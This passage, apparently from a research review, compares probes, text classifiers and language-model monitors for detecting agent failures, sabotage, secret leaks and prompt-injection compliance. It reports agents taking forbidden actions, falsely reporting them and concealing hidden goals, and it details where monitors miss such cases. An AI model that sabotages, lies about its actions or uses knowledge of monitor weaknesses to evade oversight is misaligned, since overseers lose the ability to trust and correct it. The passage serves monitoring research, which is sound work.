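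In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested more directly whether a monitor needs token probabilities. The monitor is trained only on healthy runs. It predicts each step's measurements from those of earlier steps and adds up its prediction errors, so a small but persistent change can eventually raise an alarm. It keeps separate totals for the step's text, four statistics of token surprisal, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether the call returned an error. The monitor's score is the highest of these totals.

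In four sets of runs, removing the surprisal statistics changed the AUROC by 0.000 and the share of failures detected by 0.002. The scoring rule may be one reason, since surprisal can change the score only when its total is the highest of the three. Dubey also caused most of the failures on purpose, for example by corrupting tool results or trapping the agent in a loop. A loop is so obvious from the agent's actions that measuring uncertainty about its wording does little to improve detection.

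Failures that arose naturally were much harder to detect. Of 30 runs without interference, 11 failed, and the monitors ranked those failures no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. The null result for surprisal therefore applies only to this monitor and mostly to artificial failures. It doesn't contradict Wilhelm and Kao, who used entropy from the agent's full reasoning to predict ordinary mistakes.

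Ordinary code worked better than the monitor on tasks whose answers a program could check. Dubey wrote one check that recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another that tested whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of the failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again without a false alarm. A program could also compare the expense assistant's ledger entries with the invoices, but it couldn't easily judge whether the assistant had chosen the right cost centre.

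Dubey did not test hidden states but accepts that they work better than such measurements when the operator has the model's weights, citing Ruan and colleagues among others. But predicting failure from hidden states has its own problem, which affects many of these studies.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can get a high score just by recognising hard tasks. Ruan and colleagues kept all attempts at a task together, in either the training data or the test data. This stops a probe from memorising how a test task usually ends, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks tend to look like.

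*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the run and gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, 0.1 for the easy one and 0.9 for the hard one.

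The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs are attempts at the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half correct. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though the predictor's scores do not distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

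More generally, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same model, then

AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks.

In the example, w is 0.18. As the number of tasks grows, w shrinks towards zero, because nearly every pair then comes from two different tasks. In the main datasets of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, w was at most 0.0007. An ordinary AUROC on such data therefore barely measures whether a monitor can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

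On 80,036 programming runs by three Llama-3 models, scoring each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task gave an overall AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that uses only the task's failure rate gets exactly 0.500 within tasks. A predictor that read the first five steps of each run had an AUROC of 0.686 overall and 0.543 within tasks.

Hidden states did no better. The researchers used runs in which two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They replayed the exact tokens up to the end of the first, third, fifth or tenth turn and trained linear probes on the hidden states at several layers. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The Laguna data had enough repeated attempts to make an AUROC of 0.554 or more unlikely, but a smaller signal could still exist.

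To check that their method could find a signal, the researchers inserted a feature that encoded the outcome, and the probe detected it perfectly. Other probes on the same hidden states could also predict the run's length and its software project very accurately. Both can help identify a hard task without showing how a particular attempt is going.

A simple baseline used only the number of tokens so far, the logarithm of that number, and the number of turns. On the Laguna runs, its overall AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best hidden-state probe, depending on the turn. Within tasks, its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. A long problem description or a large file may be a sign of a hard task, but it is the same for every attempt at that task, so it doesn't help predict which attempts will fail.

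A test can also accidentally reveal information about a run's total length. Some studies evaluate a monitor after the first 25% of a run, a point that can't be located until the run is over. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor, its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 at a fixed turn, with a similar amount of the run to read. Total length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so the position of the 25% mark provides useful information that a live monitor wouldn't have.

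These findings cast doubt on the probe of Ruan and colleagues but don't refute it, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not reanalyse those runs. Across 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark with tasks from ten domains, within-task prediction was better for weak models, with an AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The agents of Ruan and colleagues are much smaller than most models now in use, so their failures may be unusually easy to spot.

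Length also can't fully explain the WebShop savings, because the surface score included transcript length and did far worse than the hidden states. The rise in the probe's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.90 over three steps suggests that it detected something that happened during the run. But that could have been a page of poor search results, which would again reflect the task's difficulty. Ruan and colleagues have several attempts at every task, so computing the AUROC within tasks would largely show whether the probe detects more than task difficulty.

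A monitor that only recognises the task can still save tokens by stopping attempts at hopeless tasks. But an operator who can recognise hard tasks could avoid starting them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this using recorded runs and a budget of 2 million tokens. Qwen3.6 solved 53 tasks when it worked through them in turn, and 162 when tasks were chosen by their estimated chance of success per token. The estimates came partly from another model's results, and the simulation used each task's average token count, which a real operator would have to guess in advance.

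Adding an early-stopping monitor to that strategy did not help. In tests on Laguna's runs, it lowered the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, a change within the range of chance. In simulations of better monitors, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to be useful after five turns with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors actually tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

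The company with the expense assistant can't skip an employee's invoices just because they look difficult. It needs to know whether the current attempt is going wrong and whether a new one might go better, and it can only learn that from a within-task signal. Waiting for more steps would make the signal more accurate, at least with weaker models. On the Llama runs, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 after two steps to 0.653 after twenty, although many runs had ended by then. But waiting also reduces the number of tokens that stopping a failing run can save.

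### Missed and mistaken tool calls

An alarm about a single tool call is easier to act on, because the application can ask the agent to retry the call. Tatsat and Shater also trained their tool-need and risk probes on hidden states and compared them with the versions trained on sparse features.

| Prediction | GPT-OSS 20B: hidden states | GPT-OSS 20B: sparse features | Gemma 3 27B: hidden states | Gemma 3 27B: sparse features |
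|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, accuracy | 81.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Risk, accuracy | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk, macro-F1 | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.855 | 0.668 |

Macro-F1 gives the three risk levels equal weight, so a probe can't do well by always predicting "low". Tatsat and Shater's main results list lower values for the sparse probes (0.64 and 0.62) than the table does, but the table's figures match their published counts of right and wrong predictions.

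The hidden-state probes did better than the sparse-feature probes on every measure. On GPT-OSS, the hidden-state tool-need probe detected 82% of the steps that needed a tool, with a false-alarm rate of 18%, compared with 74% and 23% for the sparse version. The hidden-state risk probe detected 64 of 83 high-risk calls and wrongly labelled 8 other calls as high-risk. The sparse version detected 49 of 69 and wrongly labelled 20 others. The test sets differ slightly in size, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

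Tatsat and Shater keep the sparse probes anyway, because an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning. They do not claim that sparse features are more accurate. An operator could use the hidden-state probe for alarms and look up the sparse features afterwards, but those features would explain the sparse probe's score, and the sparse probe may have missed the case that raised the alarm.

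The researchers applied the same probes to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with different tools and formats. Sparse features were more accurate than hidden states in one of four comparisons, predicting tool need correctly in 87.6% of steps on GPT-OSS, compared with 84.7% for hidden states. On Gemma, hidden states were more accurate at predicting tool need, with 81.9% correct compared with 77.7% for sparse features. Hidden states were also more accurate at predicting risk on both models, but only 52% to 53% of their predictions were correct.

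The tool-need probe could be most useful for catching tool calls the agent should have made but didn't. In 760 replayed runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 343 (34.2%) of the steps that needed one. The sparse probe flagged about 258 of these steps, so the model's hidden states often contained evidence that it needed a tool even when it didn't call one.

The probe would also raise many false alarms. The study's figures imply roughly 940 steps that needed no tool, and the agent correctly made no call at about 865 of them. If the probe wrongly flags 23% of those 865, as it did in the earlier test, it would raise about 200 false alarms alongside the 258 correct ones. Tatsat and Shater didn't test a text monitor, which might do as well or better, since a request for Tesla's latest income statement obviously calls for a lookup.

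The kind of mistake an agent makes can also change completely with the setting. On the Berkeley benchmark, Gemma called a tool at 98.5% of the steps that needed none but missed only 0.2% of the calls it needed, so an alarm for missed calls would have had almost nothing to detect.

Making a probe sparse doesn't always reduce its accuracy. Ke and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's own neurons instead of an autoencoder, and tested it on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It detected missing calls with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 using one or two neurons, unnecessary calls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 using 2 to 16 neurons, and wrong arguments with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 using about 128 neurons. They report that it matched or beat two published types of hidden-state probe that used 23 to 627 times as many numbers.

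The difference from Tatsat and Shater's results may come partly from the information that an autoencoder loses. The test cases for missing and unnecessary tool calls were also easier, because Ke and colleagues left out the prompts on which the model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Including those prompts would probably lower the near-perfect scores.

Wrong arguments are a harder target. The researchers count an argument as wrong if it differs from a reference answer, which may penalise reasonable values that the reference doesn't include. The detector therefore learns to predict disagreement with the reference, which only partly overlaps with harmful mistakes. For example, a payment to a thief's account could have arguments that exactly match the email.

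Ke and colleagues also used the detectors to correct the model. The system changed the model's internal computation in the direction associated with correct behaviour only when a detector predicted a missing or unnecessary call. Across the six models, the average rate of unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls on prompts that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Making the change on every prompt also reduced unnecessary calls, but the model then made fewer of the calls it needed.

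## Recorded agent runs: detecting harmful and unauthorised actions

To catch a payment that a thief tricked the expense assistant into making, a monitor has to judge whether anyone authorised to approve it did so. A capable language model can often judge this from the transcript. Three studies from October 2026 use recorded runs of open-weight agents to compare probes with language models that read the transcripts.

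### Permitted and forbidden versions of an action

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built a benchmark from 24 kinds of workplace task, each in two versions that differ in one fact. In one task, the finance department wants the cloud bill below $5,000 a month, and stopping one cluster of servers would do this. In the forbidden version, the agent finds a note saying that another team has reserved the cluster and nobody may stop it. In the permitted version, the corresponding fact allows the shutdown. The simulated tools work in both versions, and the environment records whether the action was authorised. After reading the decisive fact, the four agents (Gemma-4 26B, gpt-oss-20b, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B) still took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs.

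The two versions are identical until the agent reads that fact, so no monitor can tell them apart before then. The AUROCs for violations at that stage were 0.48 to 0.51, which helps confirm that the data contain no accidental clue.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used much larger agents and ordered them to misbehave in some runs. The user sets an ordinary task, and in those runs the system prompt adds a hidden side task. In one run, the user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to an account named in its secret instructions. The main agents were Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. The researchers planned 700 runs per agent in 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of hidden sabotage, and 3,140 in BashArena. In BashArena, the agent administers a computer system, and the side tasks include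 disabling a firewall and leaking passwords.

Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the steps. The first step it marked as side-task work and every later step in that run count as targets, and all other steps count as harmless. Ordinary steps after the first marked one are therefore targets too, which rewards a monitor that keeps flagging steps once something has gone wrong. The researchers also dropped sabotage runs in which Haiku marked no step. This removed 20 successful attacks by Kimi K3, so the test leaves out some of the subtler cases. All 20 were in a scenario about allocating money to charities, where Haiku could not identify sabotage from a single step.

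### Why the round matters

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studies an agent that holds a secret, such as a password for deploying software, which its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over as many as 20 rounds of messages. The monitor scores each step before the agent writes its output, to detect the step whose output will contain the secret.

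Leaks tend to come in early rounds, so a monitor could score well using only the round number. Suppose 10 of 20 steps leak in round one, and 1 of 100 in round ten. A rule that scores every round-one step above every round-ten step has an AUROC of 0.91, although it can't separate leaks from refusals within a round. Raghav therefore compares leaking steps only with non-leaking steps from the same scenario and round and averages the results, which gives this rule an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

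This problem resembles that of task difficulty in failure prediction. Fayyazi and colleagues address it by computing AUROC separately for each agent and type of task. Hollinsworth and colleagues pool the steps from all scenarios, so some of their monitors' success could come from recognising the scenario or how far the run has progressed. These cues could help text monitors as well as probes.

### Probes against readers of the actions

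Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect lies, using 163,016 transcripts. Half of these contain a statement the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. To use a probe on an agent, they add a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and run the model on it once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes". The difference between the probe's two scores is the suspicion score. The best probe was usually EFC, which combines six layers and all the tokens of the added question and answer.

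The text monitors read the user's task and the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results so far, but not its reasoning or system prompt. They reasoned about each step, then scored it from 0 to 100. Each agent also monitored its own runs this way. The table compares EFC with two of these monitors on the same BashArena steps, with recall measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Agent | EFC probe: AUROC | EFC probe: recall | Haiku 5.5: AUROC | Haiku 5.5: recall | Agent itself: AUROC | Agent itself: recall |
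|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 73% | 0.976 | 35% | 0.957 | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 66% | 0.967 | 51% | 0.866 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 92% | 0.967 | 48% | 0.978 | 76% |

The probe and Haiku have almost the same AUROC on the first two agents, but the probe catches far more when false alarms are limited to 1%. The scoring scale explains some of this gap. If a monitor gives the maximum score of 100 to more than 1% of harmless steps, no threshold can keep its false alarms to 1%, and its recall counts as zero. When Nemotron monitored itself, it gave 100 to 1.03% of harmless steps, so a finer scale might have brought it within the limit.

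The SHADE-Arena results are more mixed. For each agent, the table shows the probe with the highest recall at 1%, along with two commercial text monitors.

| Agent | Probe at 1% | GPT-6.1 Sol at 1% | Probe at 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol at 5% | Haiku 5.5 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | none | 93.6% | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | none | 78.9% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 85.0% |

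On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the best probe even at a 1% false-alarm rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, it caught 60.3% of the target steps with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, just over the limit. With 5% false alarms allowed, a text monitor did best on two of the three agents. The agents were weaker at monitoring themselves. At 1% false alarms, Qwen3.5-397B caught 30.2% of its own target steps and Nemotron caught 22.4%.

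Picking the best probe for each agent after the test also overstates how well probes would perform in use, because an operator has to choose before knowing which will work. On Nemotron, a set of simple linear probes did best, and EFC caught only 29.1%. On Kimi K3, the linear probes caught 16.4%, a quarter of EFC's figure. The researchers also fitted all the thresholds, for both probes and text monitors, to the same steps they used to measure recall, so the false alarm rate on new runs could exceed 1%.

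The probes also had an advantage over the text monitors, because the agent's hidden states reflect its system prompt, which described the side task and which the text monitors never saw. Still, the probes did more than recognise the secret instructions. About a third of the harmless steps for Qwen3.5-397B came from sabotage runs before the sabotage began, and a probe that responded only to the prompt would have flagged those too. But an agent instructed to sabotage may represent its actions very differently from one fooled by an email, and BashArena and SHADE-Arena test only the first kind.

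### When the text monitor refuses

Commercial text monitors sometimes refused to read the transcript. Claude Opus 5.5 refused requests about 3,434 (16%) of the 21,720 steps that Qwen3.5-397B took in SHADE-Arena. Anthropic's safety filter blocked these requests, mostly under its policy on cyber content. It blocked about half of the target steps and about 5% of the harmless ones.

There is no good way to score a refusal. If it counts as no alarm, Opus has an AUROC at or below chance. If it counts as an alarm, refusals alone give Opus a false alarm rate of about 5%, so it cannot meet a 1% limit. In BashArena, which contains more security work, GPT-6.1 Sol refused, or its provider blocked, 8% to 16% of the steps, depending on the agent. Haiku's rate there was below 1%. Kimi K3, which has open weights, refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored.

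An operator whose agents handle security tasks should therefore measure how often candidate monitors refuse to judge its own transcripts before choosing one. A hosted open-weight monitor may be the safer choice, even if it is less capable. When monitoring Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 had a detection rate for target steps 25 to 28 percentage points lower than EFC's at 1% false alarms, but it gave verdicts instead of refusing.

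### How much of the transcript to show

The text monitors in *Telling FIBS* did not receive the agent's reasoning, though a company that hosts its own agent could easily provide it. More text can make a monitor worse, so adding the reasoning might not help.

In sabotage tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, researchers gave text monitors only the agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both. They also tested a two-stage monitor. Its first stage read both the actions and the reasoning and picked out suspicious excerpts, and its second stage scored those excerpts, seeing only them and a description of the task. The two-stage monitor performed best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor model and environment, and the monitor that read both in one pass performed best in the other. Reading only the actions was never the best method and was the worst in five combinations.

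The agents often described their side task openly in their reasoning. The monitors then tended to treat the task as one the user had requested, even though their input also included the user's instructions. Short excerpts made the mismatch between the task and the instructions easier to detect. In a coding environment with GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor, the two-stage method caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method at a 1% false alarm rate. The gain was smaller with a stronger monitor, so the method may help current models less.

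These results suggest that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with text monitors in a fairly weak configuration. They chose it because they expect reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what future models are doing. They may be right, but this choice means their results don't show whether a probe beats the best text monitor available today.

Extra text can also make probes less accurate. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the agent's earlier reasoning in the context, the AUROC of every probe fell by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron model and by 0.03 to 0.08 on the middle one. On the largest model, it changed by less than 0.02.

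### A monitor that reads the reasoning

Fayyazi and colleagues did give their text monitor the reasoning. Their linear probe reads the hidden states at five depths, without adding a question. They compare it with a language model that receives no training examples and with a word-frequency classifier trained on the same kind of labelled runs as the probe. The table gives AUROCs for predicting a forbidden action and for predicting whether the agent will lie about one in its final report.

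| Moment and comparison | Probe | Trained text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the decisive fact: will the agent violate later? | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Before the action: violation or some other action? | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the action: violation or the same action, permitted? | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before the action: all harmless actions together | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
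| Before the report: no pressure | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| Before the report: agent told of monitoring | 0.545 | 0.939 | 0.727 |
| Before the report: agent told to leave permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

Right after the agent reads the decisive fact, the probe outperforms the text-based monitors, but its AUROC of 0.58 is too low to be of much practical use. As the agent writes out its plan, the trained text classifier starts to outperform the probe, with an AUROC of 0.714 against 0.660 two actions before the violation. Just before the action, the probe is best at separating violations from unrelated actions, but the language model is better at distinguishing a forbidden shutdown from a permitted one, probably because the permission is written in the transcript.

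The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag about 10% of permitted critical actions. On new runs, it flagged 7% to 14% of these actions, depending on the agent, and 84% to 98% of violations. They don't report recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, so these figures are hard to compare with those for SHADE-Arena. Using the language model instead of the probe to decide which actions to intervene on prevented about as many violations at the same false-alarm rate.

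The probe had its clearest lead over the language model, 0.809 to 0.652, when predicting the false report with the agent's reasoning under pressure. This doesn't show that the probe is better at catching the unauthorised action itself under pressure. The trained text classifier scored 0.777, within statistical error of the probe. When the agents knew only that someone was monitoring their reasoning, both text monitors scored higher than the probe. That comparison covers 47 runs, 34 of them with false reports, and the gap between the probe and the language model could easily be chance.

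Some lies are also visible in the log. Agents sometimes took a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet done it. Among 1,081 violations by three of the agents, 70% of those followed by such a request ended in a false report, compared with 8% of the others. A program could flag these cases by comparing the times of the action and the request, without a probe or a language model.

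### What training contributes

Most of these studies compare a trained probe with a language model, but one not trained for the task, and Raghav shows that this difference matters. On test runs of Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, had 0.75. At a threshold that flagged 5.5% of the steps in runs where the agent never leaked, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. Jev caught 10 of the 38 while flagging 4.8% of those steps.

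But a word-frequency classifier trained on the same labelled steps had an AUROC of 0.96, within statistical error of the probe's. In the development runs, which always tested on a scenario excluded from training, the probe scored only 0.035 higher than this classifier on Qwen3-32B and 0.043 higher on gpt-oss-20b. Most of the probe's advantage over Jev therefore came from the labels. A company that rents its agent and cannot access the hidden states could get much of the benefit from labelled transcripts alone.

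This weakens the case for internals in *Telling FIBS*, where the probes were trained on about 153,000 labelled examples and no text monitor was. The experiment doesn't show whether a text classifier with the same training would have closed much of the gap or failed to transfer from artificial conversations to sabotage.

Raghav's results also depend on timing. On Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.75 for predicting a leak one step ahead and 0.53 for predicting whether the agent would ever leak. At the threshold that caught 82% of leaks, 59% of the runs without a leak had at least one false alarm. Because each secret was an exact string, a simple search of the outgoing message would have caught every leak in this test. A probe would be more useful when the agent paraphrases a secret, but Raghav did not test this case.

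### What the probes recognise

A probe may detect that an agent is about to take an action without detecting that it is forbidden. Raghav replayed the steps where the agent leaked a secret, with the rule changed to allow sharing, and the typical score did not change. In new runs, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures made right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rule allowed them. Among later disclosures, it flagged 61% of the forbidden ones and 33% of the permitted ones. This monitor would raise frequent false alarms on an assistant that has to send passwords to authorised colleagues.

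Fayyazi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including permitted versions of each action in the training examples, so their probe had to learn something about authorisation. They conclude that the probe detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. This is useful when an agent knowingly breaks a rule, but not when a stranger has fooled the agent into believing the action is authorised.

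This happened with the planted instructions in AgentDojo. When the planted text claimed to come from the user, the agents treated it as a real request and the probe did not flag it. After the researchers retrained the probe on examples from 29 AgentDojo tasks, it could distinguish obeying a planted instruction from only reading one or doing ordinary work, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on held-out tasks. A probe trained on knowing violations would therefore probably miss the expense assistant's payment to the thief, and the company would need labelled examples of successful injections.

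Visible text sometimes isn't enough to determine whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial is a lie from one version and true from another, so a text monitor can't distinguish the two without information about which version wrote it. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated true denials from false ones with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the versions and 0.63 to 0.83 on the other three.

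The logprob tier did just as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and used the difference between the logprobs of the two possible replies as a score. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The researchers had kept only denials where the model's reasoning agreed with the label, so a monitor that could read the reasoning would have found the answer stated there.

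### The price of a second reading

The strongest argument for probes in these studies is that they need far less computation than a language model monitor. Fayyazi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed to check one action. Their probe needs about 56,000 to 130,000, because the agent has already computed the hidden states. The language model monitor reads roughly 3,500 to 4,400 tokens and then reasons about them, which takes more than 100 trillion operations even if it can reuse its work on the earlier part of the transcript.

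| Agent | Type | Cost of the language-model monitor, relative to the agent's own turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Dense | 4.0 times |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Dense | 7.7 times |
| Gemma-4 26B | Mixture of experts | 41.2 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 63.9 times |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them. The monitor uses about the same amount of compute in all four rows, so the ratio is high where the agent uses little. A smaller monitor, or one that answers without reasoning, would lower all four ratios but might be less accurate.

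The delay may matter more to a user. The language model took 33 seconds per check, and the probe took 32 to 97 milliseconds. If the expense assistant made twenty tool calls and waited for approval each time, the language model would add 11 minutes to the run and the probe at most 2 seconds. To limit costs in BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the outside text monitors score only every fourth step and the last one, while the probes scored every step. Their probes need more computation than the one in *The Agent Knew*, because the agent's model has to process an added question twice at each step, but far less than a second model needs to read the whole transcript and reason about it.

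These savings are relative to a language model. A word-frequency classifier also takes very little compute, and it needs no access to the agent's internals. In *The Agent Knew*, its AUROC just before the action was within 0.01 of the probe's. A company with enough labelled runs to train a probe should therefore train this classifier too, and check whether the probe catches anything the classifier misses.

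## From good rankings to usable alarms

The company has to choose the score at which the application will hold a payment, whichever monitor it trains. AUROC is a poor guide to that choice because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless runs. If the company can review 5% of its harmless runs, the relevant measure is how many harmful runs score higher than the other 95%.

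Suppose a developer tests two monitors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless runs. Monitor A scores ten harmless runs above every harmful run and the other 90 below. Each harmful run outranks 90 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that flags only five harmless runs catches no harmful runs. Monitor B scores half of the harmful runs above every harmless run and ranks the other half randomly among the harmless runs. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but a threshold just above the highest harmless score catches half of the harmful runs with no false alarms.

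### From steps to runs

Agent monitors usually score every step, while the operator often pays for false alarms by the run. If each harmless step has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the steps are independent, a run of n steps stays silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per run is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a false-alarm probability of p = 0.05, independent of the other steps, a ten-step run has a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is 64.2% for twenty steps and 92.3% for fifty. To keep the rate per run at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5% for ten steps and 0.1% for fifty.

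The steps of a real run are not independent, since each one shares most of its transcript with the step before. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud notes that without independence, a false alarm rate of p per step can produce a rate anywhere from p to np per run of n steps. For ten steps at 5% each, that range is 5% to 50%. The rate is 5% if one run in twenty contains an odd-looking email that sets off the monitor at every step, and 50% if half of the runs include one legitimate payment to a new supplier and the monitor flags only that step. Independence is therefore not the worst case, and the rate per run has to be measured by counting alarms on whole runs, however much data there is on single steps.

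Raghav measured the effect on the agents that were asked to give away a secret. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per step, about 69% of the runs without a leak would have had an alarm if alarms were independent. Only 59% did, because the alarms clustered in the same runs. The 5% rate describes the workload if each alarm just sends a message to a reviewer, but if an alarm halts the agent, the relevant rate is 59%, which few operators would accept. With a stricter threshold, meant to halt at most one harmless run in twenty, the probe caught only 26% of the leaking runs by their first leak.

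Reviewers also care what share of alarms are real. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors were on safe runs. The share of false alarms would be higher in a deployment where unsafe runs are rarer.

### Gao's audit

Gao argues that a claim about a monitor is incomplete until it specifies eight things. The table applies them to Gao's own test on AgentDojo.

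| Part of the claim | What it specifies | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a text monitor could read at that moment | The visible history, up to the tool result with the planted text |
| Identity | What may not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor computes its score | Just after the agent has read the planted text, before it acts |
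| Unit | What one alarm is counted on | A case, made up of ten attempts at one task with one planted instruction |
| Comparator | The rival monitor without activations | Text statistics, tool details and forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 100 separate harmless cases |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review and blocked work | Only the delay and memory for reading activations |

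The other three settings have different targets. In Models Under Pressure (MUP), the test from McKenzie and colleagues, the monitor detects high-stakes conversations. In LASR, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written a token. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent working in SuiteCRM, a customer-management program, will fail its task.

In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor, an activation monitor and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate data, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would not exceed 5% or 10%, and fixed them before testing.

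| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 5% setting | Recall at 5% setting | False alarms at 10% setting | Recall at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP: text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| MUP: activation | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| MUP: joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR: text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| LASR: activation | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
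| LASR: joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo: text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo: activation, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo: joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo: activation, mean | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench: text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |
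| ST-WebAgentBench: activation | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |
| ST-WebAgentBench: joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped on MUP and LASR. At the 5% setting on MUP, adding them to the text monitor raised recall by 26.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 15 to 43. The 7.6-point gain at the 10% setting could be chance. On LASR, the gains at the same two settings were 10.6 and 4.1 points, and both confidence intervals were above zero. About a fifth of the LASR test requests had also appeared in the training data, but gains of 8.3 and 3.4 points remained on the 762 requests that had not. The LASR result is more persuasive because its text monitor included a language model's forecasts. The MUP text monitor used only word statistics, and a better one might do as well without activations.

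On AgentDojo, the activation monitor with the best AUROC caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. This monitor averages the hidden states over the whole prompt, and Gao had planned it as a secondary analysis. Its AUROC of 0.922 measures how well it ranks single attempts, but alarms are counted per case. One high-scoring harmless attempt out of several triggers a false alarm for the whole case, so the threshold has to be higher than it would be for single attempts. At the same 5% setting, the text monitor and the last-token activation monitor each caught two of the 38 cases, and the joint monitor caught one.

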